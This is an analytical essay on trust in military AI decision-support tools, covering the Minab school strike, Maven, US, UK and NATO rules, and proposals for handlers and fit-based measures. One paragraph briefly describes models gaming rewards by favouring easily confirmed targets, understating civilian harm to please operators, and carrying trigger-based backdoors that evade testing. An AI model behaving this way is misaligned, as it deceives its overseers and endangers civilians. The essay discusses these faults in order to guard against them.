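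The best-supported explanation for the strike on the Iranian school is that the US military relied on old intelligence. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that officers believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A reviewer who had only the old file would have had little reason to doubt it. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officers are supposed to check older target data against newer images. It adds that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies such data.

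CNN's sources also say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of them said this was for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Common Dreams' account of CNN's reporting, the warnings said that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Senator Kaine asked the defence secretary in a letter why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). If that warning did come years earlier, the military had far longer to correct its mistake than the Patriot crews had to recognise theirs.

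The reports of bypassed warnings come from anonymous sources, but a US official who defended the investigation's slow pace also told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

Maven's role in the strike is uncertain from these accounts. Semafor's sources blamed people and outdated information, and did not blame AI. The Oman Observer reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were at fault. Central Command declined to discuss the question with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* places the warnings in the Pentagon's "target-development platform" but does not name the platform. If it was Maven, the software gave a correct warning and commanders overrode it. If it was a separate database, investigators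 would need to establish whether the warning reached Maven along with the target. Even if Maven worked as designed, its speed might have encouraged commanders to skip the check, but these accounts do not show that it did.

Fewer people may have been available to object. Soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026).

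The military was also slow to learn from the strike. CNN's sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. As of early July, the command had not requested the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. XVIII Airborne Corps, by contrast, had found and fixed faults in 90-day cycles.

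On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their concern that people may be unable to verify targets at the pace of AI targeting. This does not contradict Cooper's statement that people make the final decisions, because an officer with full authority to refuse a target may still not have time to find out that it is a school.

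### What the interface would have to show

Errors in a recognition model, old data and human review can all lead to the same strike, but each requires different information on the screen. In an invented example, an officer is about to approve an attack on a building and two vehicles.

| Item | What the screen shows | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | "Missile launchers", labelled by a recognition program from an image taken in fog; in tests, 3 in 10 such labels were wrong in fog | Model |
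| Building | "Ammunition store", entered by an analyst nine years ago and not confirmed since | Old data |
| Recent evidence | New entrance in last week's image; public maps list a clinic at this address | Old data |
| Warning | "Re-check before use", overridden last night by a named officer; no reason given | Human review |

The officer needs to see that a machine labeled the vehicles and how well it performs in similar conditions. The Air Force Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, but that figure may come from older tests and may not hold in fog. The program's confidence score is a poor substitute for performance data from similar conditions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong labels, and that developers generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically. The officer therefore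 also needs the image and a quick way to request another.

The entry for the building may have been accurate nine years ago, and even a perfect recognition program would not correct it. The entry's date has to be visible wherever the target appears, including on the final strike list. Maven can give users different displays according to their role, so without deliberate design an analyst might see the date while the commander sees only a dot. The software should also compare the entry with recent images and public maps, because from an old date alone, an officer can tell that the entry may be wrong but not what has changed.

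The warning is the hardest case because, if CNN's sources are right, commanders at Minab already had one, and a larger or brighter one might have made no difference. The software could hold the target until an analyst re-checks it, much as NATO's tag keeps restricted images out of targeting. A commander might still need to override the hold in an emergency. The software should then require a name and a reason, and show both, along with any analyst's objection, to everyone who later has to approve the strike.

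A rule that holds every overdue target until an analyst checks it could be so slow that commanders would demand an end to it. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 600 of them overdue for a check that takes 20 minutes. Checking all 600 would take 200 hours of work, or ten hours for 20 analysts. If the software finds signs of change or civilian use at 60 of them, the same analysts can check those in an hour. They should still check the other 540 before anyone strikes them, because some schools are not on any map and the software may miss them.

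## What official rules require

US officers must re-check old target data whatever software they use. Other rules cover the software itself, including what its users must be able to understand, what training they get, what testing it needs before use and who checks it. Five texts matter most in the United States, Britain and NATO. The most detailed American one applies only to weapons, and the texts that cover the most countries are not legally binding.

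### Five texts and whom they bind

US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds every part of the department. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

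Another binding Pentagon rule, Instruction 5000.61, governs models and simulations. It requires validation and a further step called accreditation, in which an official certifies that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers all military AI but is not legally binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. These principles are political commitments with no penalty for breaking them.

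JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), binds the ministry's own staff. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. The software it covers includes tools for developing courses of action. According to a cover note, however, the document is in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state". Organisations that cannot yet comply may instead assess the risk and plan how to do so.

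| Text | What people must understand | Training | Testing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (binding; weapons only) | Displays "readily understandable to trained operators" | Operators and commanders learn the system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts; more tests after changes | Pentagon testers; senior officials for some autonomous weapons |
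| Instruction 5000.61 (binding; models and simulations) | Not its subject | Not its subject | Validation for the intended use | The official who accredits the model |
| Political Declaration (not binding; all military AI) | Methods and data "transparent to and auditable by" defence personnel | People who use or approve AI "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations | Rigorous tests within well-defined uses | Each government |
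| NATO principles (political commitment; all military AI) | Applications "appropriately understandable and transparent" | No specific duty | Tests within stated uses, throughout the system's life | NATO or national bodies |
| JSP 936 (binding, with exceptions) | Systems and outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Staff "suitably qualified and experienced" | Systems "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Risk owners and Responsible AI Senior Officers |

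### How much the wording demands

The requirements in these texts depend heavily on the words "appropriately" and "sufficiently". Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a supply clerk and a brigade commander need to understand different things. But if a commander complains that a tool is not "appropriately understandable" and the developer disagrees, they have no agreed test for settling the dispute.

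The directive's requirements for displays are more useful. A weapon's display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. The Patriot director who readied his launchers in 2003 did not have that distinction in mind when the system fired. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel", so someone must be able to explain the system, but not necessarily the commander. This requirement does little to help a company commander, who has no analyst to ask.

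JSP 936 contains a few duties that anyone could check. Staff must label a digital system as AI-based, and a document made with AI must say so. The ministry followed this rule itself, in a note under the foreword disclosing that AI had helped to write it. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that when software advises an operator, the ministry's staff identify other sources of the same information and where they come from. That would help a commander more than the label would.

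The training provisions in both the directive and the declaration apply to the person who makes the decision. The declaration covers people who "approve the use" of AI as well as those who operate it. Unlike the directive, it also states a reason for the training, which is to reduce the risk of automation bias. Neither text sets a number of hours or a pass mark. An inspector could not prove that a two-hour course violated either one, even if it taught only which buttons to press and not when to doubt the tool.

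The testing rules are firmer. The directive requires monitoring to detect when a change in the software or its surroundings calls for new tests, which would matter to a unit moving from desert to forest. The British text comes closest to the idea of calibrated trust, since it requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". The people responsible for the risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough and communicate their uncertainty to everyone involved in operating the system. If they did, a warning like the one in SWAP's manual about engineers would reach the commander as well as the planner.

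Defence organisations do almost all of the checking themselves. Under the directive, three senior Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review but still need testing. The armed services must also certify that weapon operators have completed their training. The directive does not apply to planning tools, so it requires no similar certification for staff officers who use them.

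### Software that only recommends

Paragraph 1.1.b of the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the omission to a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still gives the order. In their view, the software has already shaped the decision by the time it reaches that person.

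Researchers have observed faults in experiments with advanced models that could plausibly appear in military use. A model might favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, because its developers accidentally rewarded it for confirmed targets. It might understate expected civilian harm to match what the operator wants to hear. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary testing could miss this last fault, even if the Pentagon applied its rules strictly.

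The boundary between the two kinds of software is odd because the same program may fall on either side of it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritizing selected targets. A program that does this inside a missile battery has to meet the directive's standards for testing, display and training, but on a staff laptop it may not have to. Maven is a borderline case because it links directly to the artillery, and lawyers could argue over whether that makes it part of a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a similar problem among weapons. Some can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them.

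Serious arguments support leaving the directive as it is. Commanders already answer for their orders, whoever or whatever suggested them, and can be criminally liable for failing to prevent subordinates' war crimes that they should have known about. The law of war requires people who plan an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target, even if software proposed it. Instruction 5000.61 covers simulations. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, apply to its AI in general and call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. A staff officer's advice needs no certification before a commander may consider it, and a broad rule on decision support might cover every spreadsheet in the headquarters.

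These points establish who is responsible, but they do not give that person any information. A commander can take every feasible step to verify a target and never learn that the software discarded a better option. "Should have known" is also hard to apply if neither the training nor the screen gave the commander a reason for doubt. Targeting law deals with attacks, so it does not cover a battalion whose software sends it to an unsafe ford. And a person is held responsible only after the harm has occurred, as the Patriot director was.

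Planning software is still subject to the law, so the gap is limited to the directive's specific duties on displays, training for commanders and new tests when conditions change. Extending those duties to planning software would be enough to close it. Sending every planning tool to three of the Pentagon's most senior officials for review would take up their time without teaching the user anything.

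Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add four duties for decision support to the directive:

- naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that uses such software to generate targets or recommend lethal force
- having operators carefully review every machine-generated target at each stage
- keeping logs and readable records of the model's reasoning
- making legal reviews of the software mandatory

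An inspector could check for the name, the logs and the legal review. "Carefully" has the same weakness as "appropriately". It is also disputed whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The first two duties concern targets and lethal force, so they would not help with most of a planning staff's work, such as choosing routes, reserves and crossing sites.

Politicians have noticed the gap. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. One of his questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), was how the new version would guard against the risks of relying on target recommendations from decision-support systems. Oliverio reported that critics' concern at the congressional hearing that September also went beyond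 weapons that select their own targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a less detailed House version that defers more to the Pentagon, and says it was uncertain whether the legislation would pass.

### Faster adoption and the duty to test

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It requires officials to eliminate "blockers", including "test and evaluation and certification", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

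The strategy does not cancel any of the duties described above, and no board can waive the law of war. But most of the duties on training, displays and testing come from Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the board appears able to waive them. The directive's own waiver is much narrower. It allows the deputy secretary to excuse a weapon from the senior review in urgent cases, but it does not cover testing or operator training.

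Hegseth also wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a developer releases a new version every 60 days, the Pentagon installs each one on day 30, and a full test takes 60 days from release. Each version would be in service from day 30 to day 90, but its test report would not arrive until day 60. Soldiers would therefore have a finished report on the version they were using only half the time. A commander who wanted to know whether the tool had passed its tests would need to ask which version passed.

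Speed can also help. The strategy calls for gathering operators' feedback within days, and XVIII Airborne Corps improved Maven through similarly short cycles. A newer model may also make fewer mistakes than an old one. The greater risk to trust is what the department measures. The strategy ties future funding mainly to how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Following bad advice raises usage as much as following good advice. If an officer rightly switches a tool off for a week, it will look like a failure unless the measure of mission effect is good enough to correct for the drop in usage.

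Trump's June memorandum also aims to speed adoption, and it rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on the subject. But it calls for "rigorous" testing and orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write standard test methods. It also orders a curriculum covering AI's "capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". Both were due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, and neither is confined to weapons. The White House also wanted a policy within 90 days on governing AI in national security systems. Depending on what the agencies write, these measures could together close much of the gap for planning tools without any change to Directive 3000.09. However, a battalion would not learn from a general course on AI where its own tool fails.

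### Advice for commanders who cannot wait for new rules

In April 2025, CSET made five recommendations for managing the risks of decision-support software. They have no official force, but a commander could start carrying out most of them without permission from Washington.

The first measure is to limit use in advance. Commanders would decide when, where and for what purposes their units may use a tool, and prepare them to change its settings as conditions and the acceptable level of risk change. This would turn the official phrase "well-defined uses" into an order that a sergeant can follow. The second measure is to train operators on the tool's limitations as well as its capabilities, with an examination and a formal qualification for those involved in lethal operations. The examination would give the phrase "sufficiently understand" a standard that operators can pass or fail.

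CSET also wants units to renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists, operations analysts and testers. The tool and its users would then pass or fail together. That seems right, because a staff that never questions a good tool can still make bad decisions with it. But if certification takes a battalion staff of 12 two days every six months, the staff would spend 48 working days a year on one tool, and it may have several.

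The fourth recommendation is to appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit, modelled on the officers who run safety programmes. This person would pass on news of faults, teach colleagues and report incidents up the chain of command. Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee whole organisations within the ministry, so they would probably not be present when a battalion's plan goes wrong. A unit's own officer would be present, but may also have several other duties.

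Finally, units would record both the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. For planning tools, someone first has to decide what counts as an incident, since a failed plan may have many causes. Invented facts, outdated inputs and missing factors such as the weather are faults that are visible before any battle. Units should also record how often they use the tool, because 12 faults in 60 plans would be a reason to stop using it, while 12 in 2,000 might not be.

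### A battalion with a week to go

A hypothetical US infantry battalion receives a new planning tool seven days before deploying to forested mountains. A language model drafts courses of action, and a fast simulation ranks them by time and losses. The tool cannot send orders or fire anything. It comes with a two-hour online course and a summary of the developer's tests of the previous version in desert terrain. The commander wants to know what the rules entitle the battalion to.

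| Duty | Does it cover this tool? | What the commander can check within the week |
|---|---|---|
| Clear displays and training for commanders (Directive 3000.09) | No, because the tool is not part of a weapon system | Nothing |
| Accreditation for a specific purpose (Instruction 5000.61) | Yes for the simulation; doubtful for the language model | Whether the certificate names this version, forested mountains and battalion plans |
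| "Explicit, well-defined uses" (Pentagon AI principles) | Yes | Whether a written list of uses exists |
| "Appropriate understanding" of the technology (Pentagon AI principles) | Yes | Nothing definite |
| Training to reduce automation bias (Political Declaration) | Yes, but only as a promise by the government | Whether the course shows any of the tool's mistakes |
| Verifying targets (law of war) | Only for attacks within the plan | Whether the staff confirmed each target from a source outside the tool |

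The accreditation duty has the most force because it requires a document that someone has either signed or not. If the certificate covers only desert, the commander can refuse to use the rankings and cite a binding rule. The duty is harder to apply to the language model, because Instruction 5000.61 was written for models that represent something in the real world, such as a tank crossing a field, and a program that writes plausible plans does not clearly fit. The language model is the part of the tool most likely to invent a bridge, yet it may have no certificate to inspect.

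A British battalion with the same tool would be in a stronger position, since JSP 936 covers such tools by name. Its commander could insist on the AI label and ask who owns the risk and what evidence that person accepted. If the ministry had relaxed any requirement for this tool, it would have had to assess the added risk, and the commander could ask for that assessment. A statement of the conditions the tool was designed for would be even more useful, but JSP 936 states only that the ministry "should" produce one. The battalion might also learn that full compliance has not yet been achieved and will take some time.

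Neither battalion could make up for missing tests by itself. Suppose the staff runs the tool on 20 past exercises, already knowing which plans were unworkable, and the tool makes no serious errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tool's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 14%. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 exercises without a serious error. At half an hour each, these would take nearly 30 hours in the busiest week of the year, and few battalions have 59 suitable exercises on file.

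The commander can restrict the tool in line with CSET's recommendations. The order might allow the staff to use it for march timings and fuel, which an officer can check with a map and a calculator, but forbid its use for forecasting losses until the testers have tried it in forest. One officer would record faults. Two planners would spend an afternoon looking for errors that a colleague had hidden in drafts, and only those who found most of them would operate the tool. No official text requires the commander to do any of this, and the battalion's low usage might count against the tool under the January strategy.

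## Proposals to base trust on something other than explanation

A battalion that uses its tool only to calculate march timings and fuel misses any better plan the tool might have found. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that armies will have to be less cautious. Andrew Hill holds a chair in management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is chief of fires at US Army Cyber Command. Their article in War on the Rocks opens in 1863, during the American Civil War, when the Union general Ulysses Grant proposed to take Vicksburg by leaving his supply lines behind and marching between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Sherman predicted disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to put many commanders in Sherman's position.

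### The case against requiring full explanation

Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced systems will make far better strategic judgements than people in some complex domains, because they find faint patterns in huge datasets and can practise against themselves.
2. The more creative a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand immediately.
3. No explanation can convey the system's real reasons in the time available. The system may offer a comforting story instead, much as parents explain presents with Santa Claus, and nobody can verify it at the speed of war.
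4. Results can justify trust without an explanation.

If all four are true, a commander who insists on understanding every plan will reject some of the best ones and may lose to an enemy who does not insist on this.

Software will very likely find plans that no officer would have considered. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* describes how the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in 2016. A later version learned by playing itself 4.9 million times, and each game had fixed rules and a clear winner. An army cannot get that much practice from real wars, so a planning system would have to practise in simulations, and might learn to exploit their faults. In SWAP, the Norwegian prototype, tanks could drive through minefields, so software that practised there would learn to attack through them.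 An officer would spot that error, but a plan that exploited a subtler one could seem brilliant.

The second premise is weaker. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo made a move that it calculated a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing. Fan Hui, a professional player who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad. He later explained that it had connected all the stones already on the board. By then he knew how the game had gone, whereas a commander must approve a plan before knowing how it will turn out. But in another of Simpson's examples, an AI pilot that won a series of simulated dogfights 5–0 strongly preferred to fly straight at its opponent and shoot, which human pilots avoid because they might collide. Anyone can understand that tactic without hindsight, even if they doubt it would work outside a simulator.

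Sherman also understood Grant's plan, but he thought it was too risky because it depended on the army managing without its depots and on the enemy failing to trap it. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph that responds to Hill and Blair, adds that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure. Hill and Blair claim only that creative plans are hard to grasp at once, but they are writing about the operational and strategic levels of war, where staffs often have days to study a plan.

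The third premise is that an explanation describes the model's computation, but a commander mostly needs reasons for the plan. Those reasons can be useful even if they are incomplete. If software recommends a ford and gives the water's depth of 1.1 metres as the reason, a patrol can measure the water, whether or not that figure influenced the model. Pfaff agrees that commanders do not need "total explainability", since they already rely on tools they do not fully understand.

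Explaining what the software counts as winning is only a partial explanation, but it is especially important for creative systems. AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. This is harmless in Go, but planning software built the same way might accept 300 more casualties to raise the chance of taking a bridge by one percentage point.

Some plans will still rest on a judgement that nobody can check in time. Suppose a conventional plan has a 60% chance of success, and the software estimates an 80% chance for a strange one. The commander thinks the strange plan has only a 20% chance if the software has misjudged the situation. If *t* is the probability that the software's estimate is sound, the strange plan succeeds with probability 0.8*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*), which exceeds 60% only when *t* is above two-thirds.

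The fourth premise is that results can justify that much confidence, but results accumulate slowly in war. If a staff's own plans succeed 70% of the time and the software's succeed 80% of the time, a headquarters would have to try about 120 of the software's plans to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. At one operation a week, this would take more than two years. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then, whereas Sherman's trust in Grant concerned the same man throughout.

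The results are also ambiguous. Pfaff points out that a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious pattern. Exercises and ratings like the Air Force's viability scores produce results sooner, but neither involves an enemy who is really trying to win.

### Agreement between several models

Hill and Blair propose a substitute for explanation borrowed from artillery, where a battery fires only if independently calculated solutions match within a set tolerance. Several independently developed AI systems would study the same problem. If they agreed, their recommendation would go to the commander; otherwise, a person would investigate.

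This works only if the systems make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from other questions and any two forecasters who call a surprising event unlikely will share an error. The models were also much older than those available in late 2026.

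More recent evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

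Suppose two models each judge whether a plan will work, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will be wrong in only about 6% of the cases where they agree. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.77, they will be wrong in about 18% of those cases, so the second model adds very little. For example, models that read the same outdated entry for a school could all wrongly identify it as a naval base.

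Requiring systems to agree would also filter out the plans that Hill and Blair most want. If one system proposes Grant's march and two propose something conventional, the march fails the test. A person then has to decide whether the unusual plan is brilliant or mistaken, and needs reasons to do so. Two good staffs may also write different plans for the same mission, so disagreement is weaker evidence of error in planning than it is in gunnery. Disagreement is still a useful warning that takes little effort to get, particularly if the second opinion uses different data.

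### The user as a handler

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Gabriel Wood of Hamburg University of Technology bases trust on familiarity. Wood compares a soldier who works with an opaque system to the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot inspect the dog's mind, but learns through long training with it what the dog can do and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood mainly discusses autonomous systems, but the idea can extend to planning software.

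Under one proposal, a headquarters would assign a few officers to a planning tool before its developers finished training it. The officers would learn what data it used, watch it make mistakes and try to make it fail with misleading or unfamiliar cases. During operations they could halt its use. Afterwards they would help technicians investigate errors and have a say in retraining. This could suit a non-expert commander well, because the commander could question these officers as easily as the rest of the staff.

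XVIII Airborne Corps came close to this with Maven, when soldiers worked beside the system's engineers and learned to switch off failing algorithms. This approach would be much harder with a general-purpose language model that a company has already trained. The handlers could still join in when developers adapt and test the model for military use, but they would miss the original training, which shaped most of its behavior.

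Wood wants handlers to develop reliable "gut feelings" but reports no experiment showing that they do. Wood also concedes that owners who know their dogs well do not always predict the dogs' behaviour accurately, and that handlers need some technical knowledge. A unit could test its handlers by giving them 50 new cases and asking which ones the tool will get wrong. It should rely on the handlers' instincts only if they do better than officers who have only read the test report. Handlers would need many exercises with planted errors because a mistake in a plan, unlike most mistakes by a dog, is often not obvious at once.

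The analogy has other limits, several of which Wood discusses. A fault in networked software can spread to many units at once, and an enemy can tamper with its training data. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

Another weakness of the comparison with dogs is that an update can change a system's behavior overnight. Wood gives handlers a say in retraining after mistakes but has no rule for updates that a vendor sends out. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) showed the need for one, since an update can make a system more accurate but the team less effective if the new errors occur where users have learned to trust the system.

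For example, an old version makes ten errors in 100 cases, nine of them in snow. Its handler checks every snow case by hand, so only one error gets through. A new version makes six errors, but only one is in snow. If the handler still checks only the snow cases, five errors get through. The handler therefore needs a list of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and time to look for failures in the new version before the old one is withdrawn. The 2019 paper also proposes a training method that penalises errors on cases the old version got right, which lets developers trade some accuracy for consistency.

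### Fit with the environment

Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs the War College's press, accepts ordinary reliability testing for what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call puzzles, which have a right answer, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. The enemy's intentions are a mystery, which more data may not resolve. For mysteries, Pfaff would judge whether the people, software and data together fit their environment well enough to support sound decisions.

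In the monograph's opening example, software detects that armoured vehicles in a valley are unusually far apart. The staff suspects a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences, and searches for radio signals and supply movements that would support either idea. In a shorter commentary, *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) defines three kinds of fit that the staff could apply to this case.

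| Kind of fit | What the staff assesses | Question about the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system presents relevant facts accurately and clearly | Can officers see how old the sightings are, and what the sensors could not cover? |
| Inferential | Whether its hypotheses are plausible, coherent and useful for action | Do hidden air defences explain the signals better than a feint, or than nothing unusual at all? |
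| Output and adaptive | Whether it supports timely decisions and improves with feedback | If a drone finds no air defences, does the system revise its hypothesis? |

The monograph divides these into 13 measures, which commanders and staffs would rescore in every decision cycle. Reliance would be justified if the scores were good enough for the mission and not getting worse. At five minutes per measure, scoring would take 65 minutes. A division would have time for this, but a company with an hour to plan would not.

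A few of the measures are exact. To assess how well software detects anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the software finds). If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For example, if there are 40 real ambushes, a program that raises 50 alarms and finds 30 of the ambushes has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. A second program that raises 32 alarms and finds 24 of the ambushes has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Both have an F1 score of about 0.67, but the second misses six more ambushes. A commander should therefore see precision and recall as well as the F1 score.

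Most of the other measures depend on the staff's judgement. Officers would rate how well each hypothesis explains the evidence, but much of that evidence reaches them through the software they are rating, so a system could score well by selecting facts that fit a coherent story. Pfaff sets no minimum scores and reports no trial of the measures.

Pfaff also recommends "cognitive resonance", a measure of how closely a system's recommendations match the decision maker's preferences and expectations. A high score could mean only that the system recommends what the commander already favors, and a good plan could score low, as Grant's would have with Sherman. Pfaff warns elsewhere that trust based on experience can reinforce a commander's biases, and this measure could do the same.

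Regular rescoring should eventually reveal a bad update, but only after the unit has used it. A falling score could also mean that the enemy has changed tactics. To separate the two causes, the staff could run the old and new versions on the same saved situations and compare their scores before switching.

### Why commanders still need reasons

Familiarity and fit both depend on experience, which may be a poor guide to the next war. Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in supportive institutional conditions that war may not provide. An enemy will also look for situations new to the system.

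Rare failures are especially hard to learn from. If a tool makes a disastrous recommendation once in 200 plans, a unit that uses it for 50 plans has a 78% chance of not seeing one in that time. Its handlers would remember no bad experience, and its scores might look excellent.

Examining a system's reasons can reveal a fault before it causes a failure. Pfaff describes a program that was very good at telling huskies from wolves. Researchers discovered that it was relying on snow in the background, which appeared behind only one of the two animals. The program's accuracy would not have revealed this fault as long as new pictures followed the same pattern.

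Commanders also have to answer for their decisions. Simpson describes an officer whose software recommends an obviously risky plan with no obvious benefit. If she follows her own judgement, she can defend herself by accepted military standards but may give up a decisive advantage. If she follows the software and fails, she has little to say in her defence. Pfaff sees a related problem in setting the standard of responsibility. Holding commanders responsible for what they should have known may discourage them from using opaque tools, but excusing whatever they could not know would make it possible to hide human failures behind the tools' opacity.

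Subordinates also need reasons, because the US Army expects junior leaders to adapt their orders when circumstances change. A company commander who finds a bridge destroyed can choose another crossing only if someone has explained what the crossing was for. If the commander knows only that the software recommended that bridge, the company has to stop and ask.

None of this makes explanations reliable. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that they can help an experienced handler or create a false sense of security. The experiments with Israeli soldiers measured whether source data changed approval, not whether it improved judgement. Wood also notes that the Red Cross and the US Defense Department both treat explainability as a relevant factor. It makes more sense to require reasons that someone can check than a full account of how the model works.

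### A combined requirement

A workable rule would ask for reasons, a performance record and human familiarity together, because each can reveal faults that the others miss.

| What the commander needs | What would satisfy the requirement | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the plan | The goal the software pursued, the conditions for success, dated sources and known omissions | Use the tool only to suggest ideas |
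| A record for this version | Results in similar conditions, including the worst failures | Check every plan by hand |
| A qualified handler | An officer who has tried to break this version and can predict its errors in a test | Borrow a handler from another unit, or restrict the tool to simple calculations |
| A way to contest the advice | An officer with the time, authority and separate information to argue against it | Delay the decision if possible; otherwise use a plan the staff understands |
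| Control over updates | A comparison of both versions on saved cases, and a list of new errors | Keep the old version |

These requirements go beyond the official duties for planning software, and some of the work has to happen before a crisis. A company commander with an hour to plan cannot test a handler or compare two versions, so a higher headquarters would have to do both and send down a short list of permitted uses. The commander would then check only the reasons for the current plan.

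A strange plan could still pass. If software proposed a march like Grant's, the staff could calculate how long the troops could last without supplies and ask the intelligence officer how soon the enemy could trap them. The commander might send a small force first to test the assumptions. If the staff could not identify what the plan depended on, the commander could still try it where failure would do little damage and could be reversed, but should not risk the whole army on it. This rule would sometimes reject a brilliant plan. Hill and Blair are right that this is a loss, but nobody has shown that it would be greater than the loss from following bad plans that look just as strange.
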